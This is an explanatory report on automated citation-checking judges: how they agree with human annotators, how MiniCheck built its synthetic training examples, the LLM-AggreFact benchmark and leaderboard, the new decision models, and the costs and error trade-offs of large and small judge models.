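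*Verified Misguidance* compared its judge with three annotators. The judge's kappa was 0.858 with their majority vote and averaged 0.839 with individual annotators. The first figure should be higher because a majority vote removes some individual errors. The second is fairer to compare with the annotators' agreement with each other (alpha 0.811). On this sample, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves.

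Li and colleagues ran the judge a second time on the same 204 citations of laws, which separates random variation from disagreement with the expert:

| Comparison on 204 citations of laws | Same label |
|---|---|
| Judge and main expert | 86.3% |
| Second expert and main expert | 88.2% |
| Judge's first run and second run | 89.7% |

The judge agreed with the expert nearly as much as it agreed with itself, and the differences between the three rows are small enough to be due to chance. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from citations on which lawyers could reasonably differ.

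However, the main expert had also led efforts to refine the judge's rules. Li and colleagues refined the rules on a separate pilot set and fixed them before the final evaluation, so they did not tune the judge on the test citations, but the rules still reflected this expert's standard. They therefore describe the result as agreement with their protocol, not with legal truth. Comparing the judge with the second expert, who was less involved in the project, would have been a harder test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' annotators were also authors of their study, though they could not see the judge's labels.

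### Whether experts make better annotators

Annotators need enough expertise to understand the page, but knowledge beyond that may lower their agreement with the judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* asked experts in computer science to check five to eight central claims in each report, and then compared pairs of reports on the same question. The judge and the expert agreed if they picked the same report as having more fully supported claims, or if both called it a tie. Agreement was 63.3% when experts worked on questions in or near their field, and 53.3% when they worked on questions they had written about their own research.

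The researchers suggest that people who know the literature well expect more evidence for a claim. That is plausible, but these results support it only weakly. With only 60 comparisons in the first group and 75 in the second, a 10-point gap could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the groups, and another system had replaced one of the research agents. Agreement on a related measure, how many citations supported their claims, barely changed (50.0% and 50.7%).

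If the effect is real, it isn't necessarily a fault in the judge. A specialist may reject a claim because it ignores a well-known counterexample, even though it matches the cited paper exactly. That label would be wrong under the definition of support. The TREC assessors who seemed to rely on what they knew about Taylor Swift made the opposite mistake, accepting claims that the passage did not support. To address both problems, audits need to instruct annotators to judge only from the page and test whether they do.

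### Claims that people could not understand

These experts had picked their own claims, which were often not the ones the judge had assessed, so *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* ran the second check in the first table. Between them, fifteen researchers in AI and language processing received 80 randomly assigned claims with their citations and excerpts. They could call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. They could skip a claim outside their expertise, but the instructions discouraged this because skipping would have left an easier sample.

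The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 79%. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 21 of 25, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. The study gives no figure for how often the researchers agreed with each other on this task, so it is unclear how much of the 31% disagreement comes from errors by the judge and how much would also occur between two careful people.

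The researchers often complained that they could not understand claims from Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Excluding Elicit raised agreement on full support to 75% and agreement on single citations from 75% to 81%. If Elicit supplied one claim in six, agreement on full support was only about 39% for its claims. When a claim is unclear, the judge and a person may well guess differently at its meaning, and the person is perhaps more likely to reject a claim that makes no sense.

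The higher figures are a fair estimate for clear claims, but they shouldn't replace the lower ones. The researchers excluded Elicit after seeing the disagreements, and any audit of real systems will include badly written claims. Rashkin and colleagues first ask whether a statement is interpretable, which would have separated the clear claims from the unclear ones before anyone saw the results.

The 69% figure comes from randomly chosen scientific claims, some of them obscure, judged by a demanding standard. Many of the claims behind the 98% figure were about sport and entertainment, and the judge had already selected the pages. Nobody has tested the same judge under both sets of conditions, so it is not known how much of the gap reflects differences in the judges' ability.

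### What an informative check would contain

An informative check would mostly label claims that the judge accepted. Suppose an auditor took the verdicts from the AI Overviews study and had annotators label 500 claims, with 400 drawn at random from the accepted claims and 100 from the rejected ones. If the annotators found that 8 of the 400 were unsupported, the error rate among accepted claims would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 3.9%. Assuming the rejections were all correct, the false acceptance rate would be about 14%, with a range of 7% to 24%. That range is still wide, but it would exclude the 57% that the existing check can't rule out. The labels on the 100 rejected claims would show whether the assumption was reasonable.

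Annotators would receive every cited page as the judge saw it, with a way to search the text, but would not see the judge's verdict, reasoning or chosen evidence. Since people also overlook passages, a second round could show them the evidence found by the judge and the other annotator, without revealing who found what. Recording the answers from both rounds would help distinguish disagreements caused by missed evidence from differences of opinion.

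At least two people who had not written the judge's prompt would label each claim, and the auditor would report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. The labelers would use the judge's definition of support, including its rule for half-supported claims. They would have separate answers for a claim they can't understand and a page that didn't load properly, so that neither counts as an ordinary disagreement.

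The auditor would then publish the full table of human labels against verdicts, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did, along with the number of claims that received each verdict in the whole audit. Readers could use these to weight the results correctly, apply a strict or lenient rule, and estimate both error rates.

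## Small models trained to check claims

Most of the judges in these audits are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. A much smaller model can be trained only to decide whether a document supports a claim. It needs no instructions because it learns what counts as support from thousands of labelled examples, and it is cheap enough to check every sentence a chatbot writes. These examples are hard to get because labelling real mistakes by hand is slow and researchers need most of the existing collections for testing. *MiniCheck*, published in 2024, addressed this shortage by using GPT-4 to write and label most of the new examples.

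### How to make the training examples

Earlier researchers had created examples of unsupported claims by swapping a name or adding a "not". Older summarising programs made mistakes like these, but newer models make subtler ones. MiniCheck aimed for examples that a checker could get right only by looking at every fact in the claim and combining sentences from the document.

One of their two methods starts with a claim and generates a document for it. In one example, the claim is a Wikipedia sentence stating that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence gives the stadium's original capacity as 1,500 and the other mentions a renovation that doubled it. GPT-4 then writes a short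 news article that includes all these sentences but doesn't draw the conclusions, so the article supports the claim without containing the number 3,000.

GPT-4 then writes the article again with one sentence left out:

| Article | Whole claim | Over 5,000 were staying there | The capacity is 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Renovation left out | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
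| Original capacity left out | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Number of people left out | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

All four articles are about the same stadium and caravan, so a model can't learn to accept a claim just because its topic matches the article's. It also can't learn to judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, because each claim appears with both labels.

When the researchers left out a sentence, the article still supported the claim in 53% of cases, which they discarded. They had GPT-4 check the few remaining sentences and facts instead of the finished article, because it makes fewer mistakes on short texts.

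The other method starts with a real document. The researchers collected about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words and cut each into three parts. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of each part to serve as the claim. A program then deleted the sentences of that part one at a time, and GPT-4 decided which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. Applied to the stadium article, this method would produce the second row of the table by deleting the sentence about the renovation. The researchers also paired each summary with the other two parts of its article, which sometimes repeat the same information in different words.

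Each method produced about 7,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an older collection of entailment examples, and used all 35,000 to train Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The examples based on real articles came last so that training would end on text written by people.

Many of GPT-4's labels were wrong. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-4's labels matched the final labels on 80% of the examples from the first method and 78% from the second. Before discussion, the researchers' individual labels matched the final ones on 85% and 88%. Some examples had no clear answer. In one, the claim is that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

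Leaving out the 14,000 new examples lowered the model's average balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%. A model can still learn a general pattern from imperfect labels, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. Constructing the examples carefully mattered more than labelling them perfectly. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4 to insert errors into correct summaries, and a model trained on the results did worse than chance on held-out examples like the stadium one.

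### GPT-4's accuracy at a fraction of the price

The best MiniCheck model scored 74.7% on the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Checking all 13,000 or so claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, about 450 times as much. MiniCheck's cost covers roughly 18 minutes on one graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour. The cost per claim would be higher if the card sat idle for most of the day, and GPT-4's price in 2024 is a poor guide to what a general-purpose judge costs now.

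GPT-4 and MiniCheck have similar averages, but their scores differ widely on some datasets. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite, GPT-4 scored 80.4% and MiniCheck 72.2%. On ClaimVerify, which has sentences from AI search engines, MiniCheck scored 74.6% and GPT-4 67.6%. MiniCheck reads long documents in pieces of about 500 words, so it can't combine two sentences from different pieces. That may have lowered its score on WiCE, where documents average nearly 1,700 words, but ClaimVerify's documents are even longer and MiniCheck still did better than GPT-4 on them.

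Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, followed the same approach. It was trained on examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which announced the public ranking for the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, put it in first place, ahead of much larger general-purpose models, and attributed its performance to the quality of its training data.

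### What is in LLM-AggreFact

The benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. The counts below, from Hobbs and Hinson, are for the test portion.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles, several sentences each | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of broadcast interviews | 726 | 24% |
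| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences, checked against the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning, checked against Wikipedia | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines, checked against the pages they cite | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 76% |
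| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Text that models wrote from supplied documents | 16,371 | 8% |

Three of these datasets resemble the task of checking citations to web pages. ClaimVerify is the closest because it consists of Liu and colleagues' human ratings of AI search engines. WiCE also uses real citations, but people wrote the sentences. Some answers in ExpertQA came with citations, while the documents for others were retrieved separately. The other eight mostly test whether a summary or answer matches a supplied text, which is usually cleaner and shorter than a web page.

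The benchmark counts partially supported claims as unsupported in the datasets that had a label for partial support, including WiCE and ExpertQA.

The headline score is a plain average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{d=1}^{11} \text{balanced accuracy}_d$$

The benchmark's score gives its eleven datasets equal weight, so RAGTruth, which supplies 56% of the claims, counts as much as WiCE, which has 358 claims. Without equal weighting, a few large datasets would dominate the score. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, calculated the score both ways for a commercial checker on 495 of the benchmark's claims. The checker scored 73.3% when they weighted the datasets equally and 79.3% when they pooled all the claims.

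The drawback is that a few claims affect the headline score far more than others. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, and a mistake on any one of them lowers the score by 0.08 points, about 265 times as much as a mistake on a supported claim in RAGTruth.

### Decision models and the current leaderboard

Decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard by 15 November 2026, when Hobbs and Hinson last copied it. These models return one option from a fixed list, with a probability, and write no text.

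| Model | Maker | Parameters | Average of 11 | ClaimVerify | ExpertQA | WiCE | Average of these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 | 75.9 | 60.4 | 87.1 | 74.5 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 | 78.6 | 59.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 | 75.8 | 60.6 | 87.1 | 74.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe AI | Not listed | 78.7 | 76.9 | 59.9 | 83.9 | 73.6 |
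| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not listed | 78.5 | 76.8 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 | 71.4 | 60.1 | 85.1 | 72.2 |

The top three models tie on the three datasets that most resemble web citations. Hobbs and Hinson's own GauntletScore, which combines several models, also reached 79.5 overall.

A text generator writes its verdict one token at a time. If x is the prompt, with the page and the claim, the probability that it writes an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ is

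$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x)$$

The same verdict can take many forms, such as "Supported" or "Yes, the page states this", so a program has to work out what the answer means. A decision model receives the list of options along with the page and the claim, and its whole output is a probability for each option:

$$P(\text{supported} \mid x) + P(\text{unsupported} \mid x) = 1$$

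This is what Do Rosario and Atef call a native probability. They work at the company CustomGPT.ai, and found no statistically significant difference between Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on their 495 claims. A program can sometimes reconstruct a similar number from a text generator's token probabilities, but OpenAI doesn't release those for GPT-6 Astra. Asking a generator to state its confidence is no substitute, because it produces that number the same way it produces any other text.

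One request to Jev can contain several questions. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party guide, gives an example with four questions about a customer's complaint over a failed payment: who should handle it, how urgent it is, how frustrated the customer is and whether they want a refund. Jev answered all four in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write its reply. An auditor could ask in one request whether a page is relevant to a claim and whether it supports the claim, and get a separate probability for each.

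MiniCheck already worked in much the same way. Its score is the probability that its next token is "1", for supported. The new models differ mainly in accepting any question with a fixed set of answers. The leading ones are also about 35 times MiniCheck's size, but they are still cheap. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so checking a thousand claims costs about five cents at 1,139 tokens each, the average in Do Rosario and Atef's test. Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own computer, reports that the 9-billion-parameter Nimble took 91 milliseconds per decision in a game of Pac-Man on a laptop. A web page would take longer to process.

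In exchange for this speed, the user gets a verdict without a reason, as Rao (2026) points out in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*. An auditor can't ask for a quotation and check that it is on the page. The MiniCheck researchers describe the same limitation in their own model and suggest splitting a rejected claim into facts and judging each one. That would identify the wrong fact in the stadium claim, but not the sentence in the article that the model relied on.

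### Why scores stay below 80

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The table compares the same test claims.

| Dataset | MiniCheck (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| ClaimVerify | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Average of the original ten | 74.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 |

AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA hold the average down. Without them, nimble-v4-max would score 82.9 on the other nine datasets instead of 79.5 on all eleven.

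The low scores on AggreFact-CNN seem to come from the checkers rather than the labels. The summaries are mostly right, with one wrong detail among several sentences, and the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested caught only 21 and 19 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore reached 76.5 on the same claims, so a score well above the leading single models' 64 to 68 is possible with these labels.

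Wrong gold labels are another possible cause, because they limit how high even a perfect judge can score. Let a be the share of "supported" labels that are wrong and b the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. A judge that makes no mistakes would then score

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{a + b}{2}$$

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, found such errors in AggreFact, the source of the two news datasets. They examined 101 summaries that were labelled as supported but that GPT-4 had rejected. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation correctly identified a mistake that the annotators had missed. They conclude that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong, and attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to crowd-sourced annotation. However, the leaderboard's announcement describes all of its datasets as labelled by experts.

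Label errors of this size can't explain why scores stay below 80. If 6% of the labels in each news dataset were wrong, and all the wrong labels were "supported", a perfect judge would score about 97% on AggreFact-CNN and 94% on AggreFact-XSum, which would lower its headline score by less than one point.

However, the 6% is a minimum, because Laban and colleagues didn't check the summaries that GPT-4 had accepted and the annotators had rejected. Errors there could affect scores much more. If ten of AggreFact-CNN's 57 "unsupported" labels were wrong, a perfect judge would lose almost nine points on that dataset. But the check might have slightly overcounted errors, since the annotator read GPT-4's explanation before deciding.

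ExpertQA is more likely to have a labelling problem. The leading systems all score between 59 and 61 on it, as GPT-4 did in 2024, while scores on WiCE have since risen by several points. Hobbs and Hinson tested a general-purpose frontier model on 272 of ExpertQA's claims, and it scored 60.3. Guessing scores 50, so these models agree with the labels only slightly more often than chance.

For a perfect judge to score 60, a and b would have to add up to 80%, for example if 10% of the 2,971 "supported" labels and 70% of the 731 "unsupported" ones were wrong, which is 22% of all the labels. That error rate is high, but GPT-4's labels for MiniCheck's training examples were about as inaccurate. Some experts may also have relied on their own knowledge instead of the document, as some TREC assessors seem to have done. The claims may instead be too hard for current models. Having several people relabel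 a sample after reading only the supplied text would help settle the question.

Different standards of support probably explain less. The eleven datasets come from different teams with different instructions, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict for another. But MiniCheck reports that choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised its best model's average only from 74.7% to 75.1%.

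Using less realistic errors can make labels more reliable. Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called SummEdits by verifying a few summaries, making many small edits to each, and having the same annotator decide whether each edit introduced an error. Agreement between people was about 0.9 because the annotator already knew the document and had to judge only the change. The MiniCheck researchers left SummEdits out of LLM-AggreFact because they wanted mistakes that models had made on their own, which are harder for people to label.

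### How to read the ranking

The test labels have been public for years, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training. This makes the differences between models less reliable, but it can't explain why scores are low, since a model that had memorised the labels would score near 100. Developers can also tune a model to patterns in these eleven datasets without training on the test claims, and the gain might not carry over to other web pages.

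Private test data reduces both risks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, raised the private share of its index of decision models from 25% to 45% in November to guard against such gaming. The index covers general decisions, not only whether a source supports a claim. Its top three models, Drex Max v1.1, GLiDE v1.2 and Mammoth 27B, are not among the top six systems on LLM-AggreFact, though their makers may not have entered them. The index also reports that Clef costs $859 per million tasks, almost 13 times as much as Decider v1.2 at $68, while the two models are 0.3 points apart on LLM-AggreFact.

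A difference that small means little. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but Hobbs and Hinson calculated one for GauntletScore, from 78.5 to 80.5, and the scores of all five leading decision models fall inside it. A model could close the 0.4-point gap between nimble-v4-max and Clef by correctly judging about five more of the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN. Comparing two models claim by claim would be more precise than comparing their averages, but it requires their individual verdicts.

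Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy and make different errors, as Hobbs and Hinson note, citing Godbole and Jia's *Verify with Caution* (2025). In Hobbs and Hinson's own sample of 2,992 claims, one of the decision models accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78.7%. The general-purpose model had a similar balanced accuracy of 79.6%, but it accepted 79.7% of supported claims and rejected 79.5% of unsupported ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims were supported, the decision model would miss about 32 unsupported claims and wrongly reject about 95 supported ones, while the general-purpose model would miss about 21 and wrongly reject about 183.

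## What a larger or dearer general-purpose model buys

Unlike a decision model, a general-purpose judge can quote the text it based its verdict on. Its cost depends on which model the auditor picks. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 80 times as much per token for their frontier models, the most capable ones on general sale, as for their small models.

### The price of a verdict

Companies charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output):

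$$\text{cost per claim} = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku.

The next table gives the cost of 1,000 verdicts at these prices. The short passage is the average request that Do Rosario and Atef sent to GPT-6 Astra, which was 843 tokens including the instructions. The answers they got back averaged ten tokens. The page sizes are Anthropic's estimates for an average web page (2,500 tokens) and a large documentation page (25,000), plus 300 tokens for the instructions and the claim.

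| Text | Frontier model, 10-token answer | Frontier model, 500-token answer | Small model, 10-token answer | Small model, 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passage | $7.14 | $26.74 | $0.09 | $0.33 |
| Average page | $22.80 | $42.40 | $0.29 | $0.53 |
| Large page | $202.80 | $222.40 | $2.54 | $2.78 |

All four models cost five times as much per output token as per input token, so the input costs more than the output whenever it is more than five times as long. For an average page, that holds for outputs of up to 560 tokens. A bare verdict or a short quotation is far shorter than this, but a model that reasons at length can exceed it, because companies usually bill reasoning as output.

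The price per token is only a rough guide to the price per verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make the same 5,003 grading decisions on material such as essays and chatbot replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 11 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, although its price per token is at most 7.5 times as high, so it must also have used more tokens. Raising its reasoning effort doubled its cost.

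The price gap between large and small models narrows for very long documents, because Haiku's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens while Fable's stay the same. Fable still costs 16 times as much as Haiku for a research paper of 125,000 tokens.

### Paying for each page once

Auditors often check many claims against the same pages. In Xu and colleagues' audit, an average overview makes 13 claims and cites eight pages, so judging each claim separately means paying to process those eight pages 13 times.

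Prompt caching lowers the cost of this repetition. The company keeps the processed pages for a few minutes and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. For Fable, storing a page for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs 2.5% of the normal price. The pages must come before the claim in the prompt, because the cached part has to be identical every time. The other way to save money is to send all 13 claims in one request.

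For eight average pages and ten-token verdicts, the cost per 1,000 claims would be:

| Method | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per request | $162.80 | $2.04 |
| One claim per request, pages cached | $20.12 | $0.39 |
| All 13 claims in one request | $13.26 | $0.17 |

Caching provides most of the saving without the risk that one verdict influences another. Anthropic also halves the price of requests that can wait, which suits an audit but not a chatbot that checks its replies before sending them.

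Repeating Xu and colleagues' 98,020 verdicts with Fable would cost about $16,000 with separate uncached requests and $1,300 with one request per overview. With Haiku, the totals would be $200 and $16. These estimates assume pages of average length and no reasoning. Combining the requests may save less than the table suggests, because the judge still writes an answer for each claim. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent all of a rubric's criteria together, costs fell by 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

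### Eight judges across a 49-fold price range

Leung and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran the most direct test of whether more expensive models are better at checking citations. They gave eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same 624 pairs of claim and page, all taken from one long report on 25 subjects, including penguins and postal history. They altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect or replacing the link with one to an unrelated page.

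F1 on factual support ranged from 0.649 for the cheapest model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.750 for the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence intervals all overlapped, and Leung and colleagues conclude that cost does not predict accuracy.

Similar F1 scores can hide very different errors. The paper gives no error counts, but readers can work them out. About 115 of the 624 pairs are supported, and GPT-OSS-120B's false rejection rate is 0.470, so

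$$FN = 0.470 \times 115 \approx 54 \qquad TP = 115 - 54 = 61$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 61}{2 \times 61 + FP + 54} = 0.649 \quad\Rightarrow\quad FP \approx 12$$

For the other judges, F1 and kappa together determine both counts. The prices are relative to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Judge | Price | F1 | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | Supported claims rejected (of 115) | All errors | Balanced accuracy |
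|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 12 | 54 | 66 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 49 | 22 | 71 | 85.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 25 | 38 | 63 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 71 | 21 | 92 | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 | 53 | 23 | 76 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 10 | 52 | 62 | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 13 | 42 | 55 | 80.5% |
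| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 15 | 37 | 52 | 82.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepts about six times as many unsupported claims and rejects fewer than half as many supported ones. If used to provide a training reward, GPT-OSS-120B would often penalize good citations, while GPT-5.4-mini would more often reward bad ones.

Whether the more expensive models are better depends on the measure. The three most expensive made the fewest errors in total, though Gemini 3.1 Pro made only one fewer than GPT-5-mini. The second-cheapest model has the highest balanced accuracy. The ranking also depends on how many of the claims are supported. GPT-5.4-mini made the most errors on this benchmark, but it would make the fewest on a more realistic mix in which 900 of 1,000 claims were supported. At the same error rates, it would make about 178 errors on that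 mix, Opus 293 and GPT-OSS-120B 425.

Leung and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores to the rejection of sound citations, because the judges caught most altered claims. Detection ranged from about 86% for the subtlest changes, such as crediting the wrong person, to nearly 100% for reversed statements. That explanation fits five of the judges, but the other three (GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and Flash Lite) wrongly accepted more than twice as many claims as they wrongly rejected. Some of the claims they wrongly accepted had probably not been altered. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, but only 18.4% of pairs were supported, so many of the original citations must have failed to support their claims.

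The differences were larger on relevance. GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, 0.908, while Sonnet scored 0.700 at 14 times the price. But 79.3% of the pages were relevant, so a judge that always answered "relevant" would score 0.885, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini beat that. GPT-5-mini also had the highest kappa, which corrects for such guessing (0.636, against 0.551 for Opus and 0.322 for Sonnet). The relevance prompt overlapped with the support prompt, so some of the more expensive models' low scores may come from a stricter reading of an unclear question.

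### Separating ability from strictness

A judge that accepts too little may still be good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to answer yes, has a measure for this:

$$d' = z(1 - \text{false rejection rate}) - z(\text{false acceptance rate})$$

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and higher values mean the judge is better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The measure assumes that the evidence the judge perceives follows a normal curve for each kind of claim, and that the two curves have equal width.

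The eight judges have similar d′ values, from 1.99 for GPT-5.4-mini to 2.35 for Opus. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 2.18, so the nine-point gap in their balanced accuracy is entirely due to Pro being stricter. Among the Claude models, d′ rises with price, from 2.10 for Haiku to 2.30 for Sonnet and 2.35 for Opus.

If each judge used a threshold that made its two error rates equal, balanced accuracy would be about 85% for GPT-OSS-120B and 88% for Opus, which costs 49 times as much. This three-point gain is uncertain because each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.3.

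### How far the conclusion holds

The judges may differ in accuracy even though their intervals overlap. All eight judged the same pairs, so any two should be compared only on the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. Opus made 52 errors and GPT-5.4-mini made 92. Even if they shared no errors, which would leave 144 such pairs, the gap of 40 would be 3.3 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The gap between Opus and GPT-OSS-120B is only 14 errors, and we can't tell from the published figures whether it is real.

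The gold labels probably favour Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, because both belonged to the council of six models that drafted them. Opus 4.6 came first on support and GPT-5-mini came first on relevance. The council was unanimous on 82% of the support labels, and on those either model could be marked wrong only if the reviewer overruled the council or the model changed its answer when tested again.

Leung and colleagues point to the disputed pairs, where a person settled the label, as a comparison independent of the council. On those pairs, Opus's F1 for support fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.780, the highest of all. But at least one council member disagreed with the others on every disputed pair, so this subset makes the council's models look worse than they are. The full set and the disputed pairs are therefore biased in opposite directions. A fair comparison would need labels written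 by people who had not seen any model's verdict.

The study also used only one report, with planted errors. A model that detects reversed statements well may not be as good at detecting a missing condition in a real citation.

The prices are from June 2026 and have since changed. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows the price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubling on 1 December, when a promotion ended. A finding that cheap judges are competitive may well still hold after prices change, but a ranking by value for money won't.

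### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences between companies, such as training data. In an older example, *HalluGuard* (2025) reproduces scores from the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, where GPT-4o averaged 75.9 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 74.0. Almost a third of that gap came from AggreFact-CNN, where a few claims can move the score. On ClaimVerify, the dataset closest to AI search, GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher, 69.8 to 69.0. Bespoke Labs' larger decision model leads its smaller one on LLM-AggreFact by a margin similar to GPT-4o's.

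A larger model can also do worse. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen 3.5 on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each model received the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and had to choose supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information without reasoning first.

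| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (of 300) | 186 | 156 |
| Answered "not enough information" | 93 | 151 |
| Other verdicts that were correct | 75% | 81% |
| Supported claims recognised (of 105) | 72 | 44 |
| Seconds per claim | 46 | 123 |

The larger model's definite verdicts were correct slightly more often, but it gave none on half of the claims. The 10-point difference in correct verdicts has a 95% interval of 4.7 to 15.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

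The result is less clear for a judge that only has to answer supported or unsupported, since calling a refuted claim "not enough information" would no longer be an error. With those two labels merged, the narrowest ranges the published counts allow are 33 to 83 errors for the small model and 61 to 89 for the large one. The counts also show that the large model would reject 58% of supported claims and the small one 31%.

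The larger Qwen, the larger Gemini and the two larger Claude models all rejected more supported claims than the smaller models in their families. Three families aren't enough to establish a rule, and GPT-OSS-120B was strict despite being the cheapest judge in its study. But an auditor who switches to a larger model should expect the support rate to change even if the citations stay the same. Among the larger models in Pavlíček and colleagues' study, family mattered more than size. Gemma 4 31B gave 157 correct verdicts, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, almost the same size, gave 99.

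Results from related tasks are mixed. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that larger models generally judged better, used complex prompts more effectively and produced fewer badly formatted answers. Judging support usually needs only a short prompt and a one-word answer, so those advantages may be smaller.

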